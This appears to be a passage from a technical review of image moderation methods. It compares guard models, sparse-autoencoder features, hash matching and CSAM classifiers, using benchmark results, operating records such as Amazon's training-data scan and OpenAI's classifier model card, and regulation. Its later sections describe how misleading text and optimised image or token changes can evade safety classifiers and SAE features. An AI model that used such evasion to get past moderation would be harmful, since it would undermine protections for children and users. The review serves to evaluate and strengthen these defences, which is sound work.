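LlavaGuard also had an advantage on its own test set, because the same team had labelled its training images under the same policy. Piao and colleagues' results for QwenGuard-7B show how large this advantage can be. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's test set and 43.6 on UnsafeBench, while an ordinary Qwen model without the safety training scored 57.1 and 41.7. The training therefore added 27.5 points on LlavaGuard's test set but only 1.9 on UnsafeBench.

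### Guard models under changing policies

Piao and colleagues built their March 2026 benchmark, SafeEditBench, from unsafe pictures in LlavaGuard's test set. An image editor made a safe version of each by changing only the harmful part, for example turning a weapon into a camera. Averaged over five policies, the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B model scored 48.7, ahead of LlavaGuard-7B (44.2), QwenGuard-7B (32.8), ShieldGemma 2 (27.5) and Llama Guard (22.7). Llama Guard scored 100 under the policy that permits everything and zero under three of the others. Safety training seems to have tied these models to one definition of harm and made them worse at applying the policy they are given. However, some of the policies are deliberately strange, such as one that allows sexual content but forbids insulting national symbols.

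*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model changes its answer when the policy changes. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 questions about 265 pictures, and the correct answer to half of them is to block the picture. The main score uses pairs of questions about the same picture under two policies that require opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always gave the same answer would score zero, and one that guessed at random would average 25%.

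| Model | Accuracy | Pairs correct | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 278 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% | 134 ms |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2% | 9.6% | 212 ms |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1,038 ms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5,964 ms |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 164 ms |
| People | 89.0% | – | – |

A dictionary feature with a fixed threshold and NudeNet both receive only the picture, so each would get 50% accuracy and no pairs correct. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 did barely better, although both received the policy.

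PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained on pairs of this kind, shows that a small model can learn the skill. Its lead is less clear under policies that were not in its training data, where it got more pairs right than Gemini (70.4% against 55.9%) but had lower accuracy (69.9% against 78.3%). *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, reports a smaller gain for its own guard, from 65% to 74% accuracy when the rules change.

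*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent guard model, from NVIDIA, that also accepts custom policies. The model had an average F1 of 0.81 on two tests that combine pictures with text, compared with 0.68 for the best alternative. It wrongly flagged 3% of harmless documents, diagrams and exam questions, and scanned documents caused most of these errors.

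### One nude picture in three settings

Suppose the same photograph of a woman's bare breasts appears on a medical page about breast examination, in an online art exhibition and on a pornographic website.

A nudity feature receives the picture's embedding, which is identical in all three cases. If its activation is 6 and the threshold is 4, the filter flags all three. NudeNet receives the pixels, detects exposed breasts and also flags all three. A guard model that reads policies receives the picture, the rules and, if the service provides it, a description of where the picture appeared. PolicyShiftBench's rules for nudity give these correct answers:

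| Policy | Medical page | Art exhibition | Pornographic site |
|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | Block | Allow | Block |
| Strict family | Block | Block | Block |
| Medical reference | Allow | Block | Block |
| Creative community | Allow | Allow | Block |

Flagging everything is right under the family policy but wrong in four of the other nine cases. The policy text doesn't always give a clear answer either. The social media policy allows medical content, but its rule on exposed nipples makes exceptions only for art, culture and sport. The benchmark counts blocking the medical picture as correct, though a careful human moderator might well allow it.

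A feature could do better if the picture itself showed the setting. Anatomical labels, for instance, would change the embedding, and the filter could make an exception when a feature for medical diagrams is active. If only the surrounding page shows the setting, no method that receives just the picture can tell the three cases apart.

Guard models often misuse context even when they receive it. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the published rules of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok to write 2,166 cases about nudity, injury and dangerous behaviour. Where the answer depended on the audience or purpose, they supplied several versions of the context and counted a case as correct only if the model judged every version correctly. Human experts got every version right in 84.2% of cases, compared with 35.4% for the best model and 13.8% for LlavaGuard-7B.

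LlavaGuard recognised prohibited content better than any other model tested, with an F1 of 83.7%. It scored 35.9% on conditions about purpose, such as education or raising awareness. It scored zero at identifying when one rule overrides another, while a general Qwen model of the same size scored 38.2%. A nudity feature would probably also recognise content well but miss its purpose, while using much less compute.

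### Harm that no single part contains

Some pictures are harmful only because of the words on them. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine dispensing dollar notes with the caption "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. The paper's test has 659 harmful examples and 971 harmless ones, and each harmless counterpart keeps the picture and changes only the words. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless examples. Six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3.

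The open models mostly recognised the parts but failed to combine them. Telling them to describe the picture and the words separately before deciding raised their scores by 17.5 points on average. Even so, the best result on matched pairs was 35% with both versions right. A feature for banknotes would do worse, since it should respond about equally to both versions. Combining it with features for written words might help, but, as Zhou found with workers and excavators, detecting two things doesn't show how they relate.

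*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. A model trained for this task judged 91% of the sets correctly. Any filter that scores one image at a time would miss such combinations, whether it used dictionary features or a guard model.

### Where features might help

The methods differ most in what they cost and what they take as input:

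| | Dictionary feature | Fixed classifier | Policy-reading guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per picture | Tiny if the embedding exists | Tiny for a CLIP head, higher for a separate network | About 75 to 280 ms for most small guards |
| Adding a category | Find a feature and set a threshold | Label examples and retrain | Write a rule, which the model may not follow |
| Explanation | Feature name, strength and sometimes a heat map | Category and score | Written reason |
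| Context | Picture only | Picture only | Picture, policy and accompanying text |

The strongest argument for using features as a first pass is that established classifiers are slow or expensive to run on large datasets. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per picture, so a billion pictures would take about 21,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor. GPT-4V cost Qu and colleagues about $20 per 1,000 pictures, and at that rate a billion would cost $20 million. If a first filter that needs little compute passed on only the most suspicious 5%, the LlavaGuard run would take about 1,000 hours. However, LlavaGuard could not catch harmful pictures that the first filter missed, so that filter would need very high recall.

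No published test seems to show a dictionary feature reaching that level of recall on harmful content. The best support is indirect and comes from the CLIP-based detectors on UnsafeBench, which are mostly trained heads, not dictionary features. A trained head is also the better choice for a first pass, except for a new category that nobody has labelled yet.

Explanations are a better opportunity for dictionary features, because the reasons classifiers write are less trustworthy than they look. People agreed with 81% of LlavaGuard's reasons, but Helff and colleagues produced the reasons in its training data by giving another model the correct verdict and asking for a justification. LlavaGuard may therefore have learned to write plausible justifications that have little to do with how it reached its decision. Singh and colleagues found that asking for reasons didn't consistently improve decisions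 either, and training PolicyShiftGuard-7B to reason before answering lowered its average F1 from 76.9 to 64.6.

A single-feature filter flags a picture because the feature activated, so the explanation can be wrong only about what the feature means. PolicyShiftBench's labelling method suggests how to build on this. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed exposed nipples or had a medical purpose, and a program applied rules like "block exposed nipples unless the purpose is medical". If a dictionary had a reliable feature for each fact, a moderator could change the policy by editing a rule and see which condition had blocked a picture.

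All three models agreed on 97.5% of these facts, but such agreement is fairly easy to reach because most facts are plainly absent from most pictures. Dictionary features could plausibly detect visible facts, such as nudity and weapons. Purpose is much harder to detect, as LlavaGuard's results show. For any fact with enough labelled examples, a linear probe could replace the dictionary feature in the rule.

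## Operating records: hash matching and classifiers for child sexual abuse material

Public benchmarks contain a few thousand pictures, often with 40% or more of them harmful. Companies that look for CSAM scan millions or billions of files, almost all of them harmless. Their records show how well hash matching and classifiers work under those conditions, and a dictionary feature would have to compete with that performance. No company seems to have reported using dictionary features for this purpose.

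### Amazon's scan of public web data

In 2025, before training AI models on billions of items from the public web, Amazon scanned them for known CSAM and found 1,098,047 possible cases. It removed all of these from its training data and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, where companies report suspected abuse material. People reviewed the flagged items only after Amazon had reported them, and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

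The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%. Amazon gives no exact total, but if it scanned two billion items, it flagged about 0.055% of them, and the false-positive rate was almost the same. Confirmed CSAM made up only about two in every million items, so even this low rate produced far more false matches than true ones. For half the flags to be right, Amazon would have needed 250 times fewer false matches.

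The number of comparisons makes this harder, because hash matching checks every item against every entry on a list. If the list held ten million hashes, checking two billion items would require 20 quadrillion comparisons. An unrelated pair would then need to match only once in 18 billion comparisons to produce Amazon's million false matches.

Amazon also chose to accept many false matches. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company used a deliberately "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

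The loose threshold was a sensible choice for cleaning training data. Each false match removed one harmless item out of billions, whereas a missed match could have left a picture of a child's abuse in the data. But a false report can waste an investigator's time. Amazon could have removed everything the threshold flagged and reported only what people had confirmed. It did eventually have people review the matches. At ten seconds each, that would take about 3,050 hours, which a company of Amazon's size could manage.

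A dictionary feature with poor precision could also be good enough for removing training data, but its mistakes would probably do more damage than false hash matches, which are likely to be scattered over many subjects. The feature's false alarms would be concentrated on pictures that resemble the target, such as medical photographs or families at the beach, and removing them could leave a model with few examples of those subjects.

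In a 22 April 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked about the reports, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had since added filtering that substantially reduces false positives, but it gave no new rate.

The 4,376 confirmed cases show that web data collected for AI training contained CSAM. They are a minimum, because the scan searched for known files and the count doesn't measure new material. Other companies have also reported finding CSAM in training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 12,000 such reports for 2025, not counting Amazon's.

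### Checking before reporting

Amazon Photos, the company's picture storage service, also uses the nonprofit Thorn's Safer software for hash matching, but here human reviewers verify the matches. In 2025, the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, nearly five times the number of confirmed cases from the web scan.

Amazon's reviewers improved the precision of the reports, but the hashes themselves may not have been more accurate on Amazon Photos. Amazon doesn't report how many matches its reviewers rejected, and CSAM may be more common among the uploads than on the public web. A dictionary feature could feed into the same process if it didn't send reviewers more false alarms than they could handle.

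### How readers misunderstood Amazon's reports

For about nine months, public discussion of Amazon's reports rested on misunderstandings. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains why. The CyberTipline form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for very different reasons. A company might tick it after finding an AI-generated picture, or after catching a user uploading a known picture to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it for files it had found in data meant for training AI.

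In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article presented this as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. The press release for a Senate bill to keep CSAM out of AI models later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

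Bloomberg corrected this in January 2026. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the reports it had filed concerned AI-generated material and that all of them came from hash matches in training data. At least 78% of the reports behind the original story therefore did not concern AI-generated pictures. Pfefferkorn, who researches the subject at Stanford, wrote to NCMEC the same day and described all 380,000 Amazon reports as involving known CSAM of real victims.

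That was also wrong, as she acknowledged in an update to the letter. The Bloomberg article also included the remark about the over-inclusive threshold, which meant many of the files were probably not CSAM. NCMEC told her it had learned of the false positives only the week before. The April letter to Grassley gave the number of confirmed cases for the whole year.

NCMEC could not have found the mistake by itself because Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash, and gave no information about where or how Amazon had found the match. NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. It attributes 1.1 million of them to Amazon and describes those as containing no actionable information.

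Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC still counts roughly 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025. More than 145,000 of them involved people using AI to alter or otherwise engage with a CSAM file, and over 7,000 involved people generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn's conclusion that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume may therefore be an overcorrection.

Dataset audits that use dictionary features could cause the same confusion. If an auditor writes that a feature for child abuse activates on a million pictures, many readers will conclude that the dataset contains a million pictures of child abuse. The auditor would need to publish the count with the threshold and the share of flags that qualified reviewers confirmed, preferably giving both before the count.

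### Why hash lists miss new material

Hash matching cannot detect a picture until a reviewer has confirmed what it shows and added its hash to a list. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) names two growing sources of new material: offenders who coerce children into making pictures of themselves, and image generators. (ROOST is a nonprofit that develops free safety software.)

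Hash matching can also detect AI-generated images once they are known. According to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers, NCMEC offers a list of hashes of AI-generated CSAM alongside its other lists. This helps when people share the same generated image repeatedly, but does little against newly generated images, since each has its own hash. The guidance therefore recommends hash matching for known material, a classifier for the rest, and human review of the most serious flags.

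The problem seems to be growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. Better searching could explain part of the rise. As ROOST points out, hotline figures reflect how much people detect and report, and the true volume could follow a different trend.

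Companies also seem bad at recognising AI-generated material among the files they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled just over 11,000. Investigators need to make this distinction to know whether a picture shows a real child in danger.

Like classifiers, dictionary features could in principle detect previously unseen images. But a feature learned mainly from photographs might respond differently to generated images, much as LAION's NSFW detector did worse on generated sexual images than on real ones.

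### OpenAI's classifier for new material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for new CSAM, free to organisations that pass vetting. It published the classifier's model card the same day (OpenAI, 2026). A model card describes how developers built and tested a model and where it fails. ROOST calls this one the first for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had previously relied on a very small number of classifiers whose developers published little about how well they worked.

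The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI's general moderation model cannot replace it because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on data from past cases, under controlled access. The model card also covers deduplication, which matters especially here because many copies of the same abuse images circulate. If copies of one image were in both the training and test data, the classifier could score well by memorizing it.

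OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images but find roughly as many abusive ones, with each flag about twice as likely to be correct.

The last two findings are the same result, because if the number of true cases stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This helps reviewers, who have about half as many pictures to look at. But the precision itself is still unknown, and could have gone from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 77%. Recall is also unknown, because abusive images that both tools missed would not show up in the comparison.

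Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported something different:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led the company to act |
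| SafetyKit, a moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of content |

The 72% and the 90% come from different material and possibly different thresholds, so together they don't show that any one filter is very good. Comparing the 72% with Amazon's 0.4% also doesn't show that classifiers are more precise than hashes, because precision depends on how common CSAM is in the material scanned. On a platform where 1% of images are CSAM, a classifier that catches 90% of them with 72% precision would have a false-positive rate of about 0.35%. On two billion web items containing 4,376 true cases, the same error rates would produce about 7 million false flags and fewer than 4,000 correct ones. Precision would be about 0.06%, several times lower than in Amazon's scan.

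According to ROOST, the model card itself warns users that precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. A platform would therefore have to review a sample of its own flags before choosing a threshold or deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Unequal detection

In the model card's most troubling result, the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier is much more likely to miss abuse of Black children than abuse of other children.

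Rodriguez and colleagues think other CSAM classifiers probably have similar biases, but nobody can check until their developers publish figures. They also note that the tags use US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, may perform differently.

Unequal recall would distort an audit as well as a filter. Suppose an auditor removed the false positives and then assumed 87% recall for every group, when recall for one group was really 61.3%. The estimate for that group would be about 30% too low, and the report would understate how common abuse of those children was.

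Dictionary features offer no obvious protection against this. If CLIP represents pictures of some children less clearly than others, a feature learned from its embeddings would probably have the same weakness. Features might help find a cause, as they did with the question marks in DeepMind's prompts, but OpenAI found the disparity by using test images tagged by race.

The classifier also performs worse on the youngest children, which is worrying because the IWF is finding AI-generated images of children under two. OpenAI has not tested it on video. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* recommends that safety teams that know about such gaps send more of the affected material to human reviewers.

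Some of the strongest praise for the model card comes from people connected to the release. ROOST built the classifier into Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting content, and one of Rodriguez's co-authors, Camille François, is from ROOST. Their case for publishing error rates is still convincing, but it isn't evidence that the classifier works well. OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

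### Testing a feature when the pictures are illegal to hold

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and every viewing harms the child again. Researchers therefore cannot assemble a public test set like Qu and colleagues' UnsafeBench. This is a problem for any detector, but particularly for a dictionary feature, because inspecting the images that activate it most strongly could itself be a crime.

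*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines whether removing pictures of children from training data stops an image generator from producing CSAM. For ethical and legal reasons, the experiments use "child wearing glasses" as a harmless substitute for abuse. The best method detected 94% of the pictures of children, so it would miss 3 million in a collection with 50 million of them.

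Researchers can use a substitute like this to test how well a filter removes children from a dataset and whether a generator can still draw them afterwards, but not whether a detector distinguishes abuse from an ordinary family photograph. They could lawfully measure how well one feature detects children and another detects adult nudity, but good results on both would not show that the two together can make this distinction, because child nudity also occurs in innocent pictures of a baby's bath.

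A proper test would have to be run by an organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM. A developer could send it the encoder and dictionary, and its staff would choose a feature using one set of files, test it on another and return only the totals. OpenAI's work with NCMEC shows that controlled access of some kind is possible, at least for a large company. The staff would need to report separate totals for photographs and generated images, and for different ages and racial groups. To measure a recall of around 61% to within five percentage points, they would need about 365 images for each group.

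The harmless half of the test is just as important and much easier to arrange. It would include family pictures, medical photographs and legal pornography, which a detector has to distinguish from CSAM. Hive, which sells moderation tools, describes a detector that does this in its *CSAM Detection API Reference*. The detector computes an embedding of each image or video and scores the file as CSAM, pornography or other. Of the detectors known to be in use, Hive's is probably the closest to a filter built on dictionary features, although it is a trained classifier.

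Choosing a dictionary feature takes few labelled examples, but this gives it little advantage over an ordinary probe when access to CSAM is restricted. Probes also cope well with small training sets, and an organisation that can lawfully select a feature can use the same files to train a probe. A better argument for a dictionary is that its developers can train it without any CSAM, though no published test seems to have checked whether it would then contain a suitable feature.

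Access to detection tools is limited too. To use OpenAI's classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. A small platform can meet this condition with Coop, but a university group auditing a public dataset may not be able to. Such a group would need a partner with legal authority to confirm its findings, as the LAION-5B investigators did.

### Detection rules in the UK and the EU

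In November 2026, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, extended its hash-matching requirement to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. A covered site could not meet the requirement with a dictionary feature or a classifier, though it could use one alongside hash matching to look for new material.

In the EU, the main dispute is over private messages. A temporary exemption from the EU's privacy rules had let providers voluntarily scan them for child sexual abuse. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), its members rejected the European Commission's proposal to extend the exemption by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Earlier in March, Parliament had supported a narrower extension until August 2027, but talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments,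 ended without agreement.

The exemption therefore lapsed after 3 April 2026, while negotiations over a permanent law continued. When the IWF published its figures for the first half of the year, it urged the EU to act. The exemption covered detection in private communications whatever the technique, so a provider using a dictionary feature would have lost the same legal protection as one matching hashes. Scans of public web data, such as Amazon's, did not depend on the exemption.

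## Robustness tests: altered and deliberately misleading images

People often alter images before they reach a filter, for example by cropping, recompressing or redrawing them, adding misleading words, or changing them specifically to evade detection. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether CLIP features for nudity or injury still work after such changes. The closest evidence, from images of ordinary objects and from language models, gives little reason to think that features are harder to evade than linear probes.

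The three kinds of filter depend on different things. A perceptual hash depends on how closely a picture resembles a particular listed file, so it should tolerate recompression and takes no account of what any words in the picture mean. A moderation classifier depends on whatever patterns separated its training examples, so it is most likely to fail on styles that those examples did not include. A dictionary feature depends entirely on the embedding. If an alteration moves the embedding from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the value that the SAE's encoder computes for feature $i$, before any cut-off, changes by

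$$w_i\cdot\delta$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix. A linear probe has the same form, so neither is safer by design, and only measurements can show which holds up better.

### Ordinary changes

*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's commercial classifier, omni-moderation, was more robust to simple image changes on some datasets and harm categories than on others.

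The closest evidence for dictionary features comes from a test in which Ro and colleagues shifted a crop by one patch. Depending on the CLIP model, the activations of 15% to 32% of features tended to move elsewhere in the picture. But the test scales each activation map to the same total, so it measures where a feature activates and not how strongly. A filter that takes the maximum over all patches might still give almost the same score after the shift.

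A change of style is probably harder to handle. Qu and colleagues found that the embeddings of real and AI-generated images in UnsafeBench form separate groups, so a threshold set on real images may be wrong for generated ones.

Fine-tuning an encoder (training it further for a particular task) can also make it less robust. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artworks from 77.7% to 71.3%.

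Their remedy, SAE-FT, uses an SAE trained on the original encoder to limit what fine-tuning can change. For each training picture, let $x$ and $z$ be the original embedding and code, and $x'$ and $z'$ those of the encoder being fine-tuned. With $p$ features in the dictionary, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\lVert (x'-x) - W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{i:\,z_i=0}|z'_i|$$

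The middle term penalises any change in the embedding that the dictionary cannot represent. The last term penalises activating features that were inactive for that picture before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one of the paper's examples, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT corrected this by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature, while the "schooner" feature stayed active.

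The table compares SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning and two simpler remedies. The third column gives average accuracy on four datasets that differ from ImageNet in style or difficulty, and the last gives the share of active SAE features that stayed the same.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Shifted collections | Features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
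| Averaging old and new weights | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| Penalising any change in the embedding | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT beat a penalty that needs no dictionary by only 0.1 points, and Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal. Its lead was larger on wildlife-camera pictures unlike those used in training, with an F1 of 38.1 against 34.7, though its score there varied by about 1.6 between runs. The dictionary's main benefit is showing developers which features fine-tuning has changed. The study did not test deliberate evasion.

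The last column shows that after ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE's reconstruction error was larger than the total variation in the embeddings. A service that filters with dictionary features could break its nudity filter by updating its encoder in this way, even if nobody tried to evade it, and would need a new dictionary.

### Misleading text in a picture

CLIP recognises written words as well as objects, and its embeddings mix the two. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show a picture of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because the word "Goose" appears on it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

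CLIP's own text matching should be especially vulnerable, because it compares the picture's embedding directly with the embeddings of words. A trained probe or a dictionary feature might do better. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pictures with misleading text. By the final layer, probes for the written word were correct more than 99% of the time, but probes for the pictured object also improved from layer to layer. CLIP's activations therefore still carry information about the object, and a detector that used the right directions could still find it.

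Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used an SAE to suppress misleading text in images. They compared ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies containing such text, and selected the features whose average activation was much higher on the copies. They also included features with similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152, and set them all to zero in CLIP's last layer.

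The table shows how often CLIP named the object correctly on three datasets of images with misleading text. Defense-Prefix, the comparison method, leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds a learned token to the text that CLIP compares with the image.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
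| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing about 1% of the features raised accuracy by 4 to 25 percentage points and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is good evidence that a CLIP dictionary can separate written words from pictured objects. The paper's claim to beat the previous best method is weaker, because the SAE leads only on PAINT, by one point. The accuracies that other researchers report for PAINT suggest it has about 110 pictures, so the lead may amount to a single picture.

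Suppression worked less well on backgrounds. In a bird-recognition test where land and water backgrounds mislead the model, it raised accuracy on the hardest group only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when Joseph and colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy on the other groups.

This defence doesn't require an SAE. Hufe and colleagues identified the attention heads that pass information about written words to the class token, and switched them off. This disabled at most about 10% of all heads. Across five CLIP models, it raised accuracy on the same three collections by 9 to 31 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by less than one point.

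Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas by training a dictionary with a separate set of features for each head, then using it to choose which heads to block. The version of their method that reduces performance less on ordinary pictures averaged 70.8%, 75.8% and 71.6% on the three collections across five models. The best figures reported for *Dyslexify* are 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2%, so the dictionary seems to help somewhat on two of the three. Liu and colleagues did not test the 2025 SAE method because they did not have access to its code.

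These defences would need adapting for moderation. *Dyslexify* protects only the class token, so a filter that uses features from individual patches would still be vulnerable. Preventing an encoder from recognising text would also make it miss slurs and hateful captions. Liu and colleagues offer a version that blocks a head only when its output is unusually strong, which reduces the average loss on ordinary pictures to 0.2 or 0.3 points. But a hateful caption could also trigger the block, so a service would still need a separate tool to read the text.

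A filter based on one nudity feature does not use the text features, so words in a picture would help an image evade it only if they weakened the nudity feature. This could happen in a TopK SAE, because the text features may take some of the $k$ available places. None of these studies measured this effect or tested the defence against someone trying to defeat it.

### Changes optimised against a detector

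Someone who can study a detector, or query it many times, can search for small changes to an image or text that alter the detector's output but leave what people see or read much the same. Published evaluations disagree about how well perceptual hashes resist such changes. The 2024 comparison by Madden and colleagues found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were notably resistant under the conditions it tested.

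Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, note that these changes can shift CLIP's embeddings significantly, which affects systems built on CLIP. An SAE trained on CLIP inherits this vulnerability. Researchers have trained more robust versions of CLIP, and a moderator could train a new dictionary on one of those.

The most direct test of SAE features used language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) made optimised single-token changes to short texts and checked whether selected features switched on or off. In their main experiment, the changes could switch over 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to turn an active feature off. The main exception was features that had barely responded to the original text. These could not be switched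 on, probably because many of them never activate for any input.

Linear probes on the same models' activations were little affected by the changes. The probes detected a general property of each text, such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether a news headline was about business. Across three models and four datasets, the share of cases they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. A feature can therefore switch off even though the information a moderator needs is still in the activations.

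This does not prove that probes are harder to evade. Li and colleagues optimised the changes against the features, not the probes, and a probe might do just as badly if it were the target. The features were also not chosen as the best detectors of the probe's target property. A fair comparison would optimise changes against each detector in turn and set both to the same false-positive rate.

Ordinary rewording changed the features much less. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, about 30% of the most active features dropped out of the top group, but none of the selected features switched on or off. The second result offers limited reassurance because the selected features were the most and least active ones, which are the hardest to switch. A feature just above a filter's threshold would be easier to switch off.

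### Whether meaning protects a feature

The argument for using features to counter evasion is that a nudity feature depends on what the picture shows, whereas a hash depends on pixels, which are easy to change. Anyone who wants the picture to remain recognisable has to leave the nudity in, so the feature should still activate.

Dictionary features can extend a filter's coverage because they can respond to pictures that are on no hash list. The case for them is weaker against deliberate evasion, because a feature depends on how the encoder represents nudity, and an optimised change to a picture can alter that representation without changing what a person sees.

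Choosing features with clear meanings doesn't seem to help much either. Li and colleagues picked several language-model features with consistent, easily understood meanings and found that optimised changes could switch those off too. In Anthropic's study, a misleading cue fooled the feature-based classifier as easily as the ordinary one. Selecting only the most "semantic" features would also be difficult, because Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard interpretability measures for vision SAEs do not correlate with one another.

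Superposition may be one reason for the weakness. A network in superposition represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and a change along one also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) links this to image models' vulnerability, using SAEs trained on networks with different levels of robustness. If superposition is a cause, an SAE makes the overlapping directions easier to see but does not remove the overlap from the encoder.

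CLIP's weights are also public, so anyone can study how it responds to altered images. A service could keep its dictionary, chosen features and thresholds secret, but this would probably give only partial protection. Li and colleagues found that changes designed for one language model were less effective on another but still disturbed the overall set of active features. However, public weights let independent researchers look for weaknesses and report them.

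### Combining methods

Features might still improve a system's resistance to evasion if they fail on different pictures from the other filters. Suppose a service flags a picture when either of two filters flags it. If the filters miss shares $m_A$ and $m_B$ of the harmful pictures, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$m_A m_B + \rho\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

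If each filter misses 20% of the images it should flag, the pair misses 4% when the failures are independent, 12% when the correlation between failures is 0.5, and 20% when both filters always miss the same images. The pair can also raise up to twice as many false alarms as one filter, which is a serious drawback if the second filter catches few images that the first misses.

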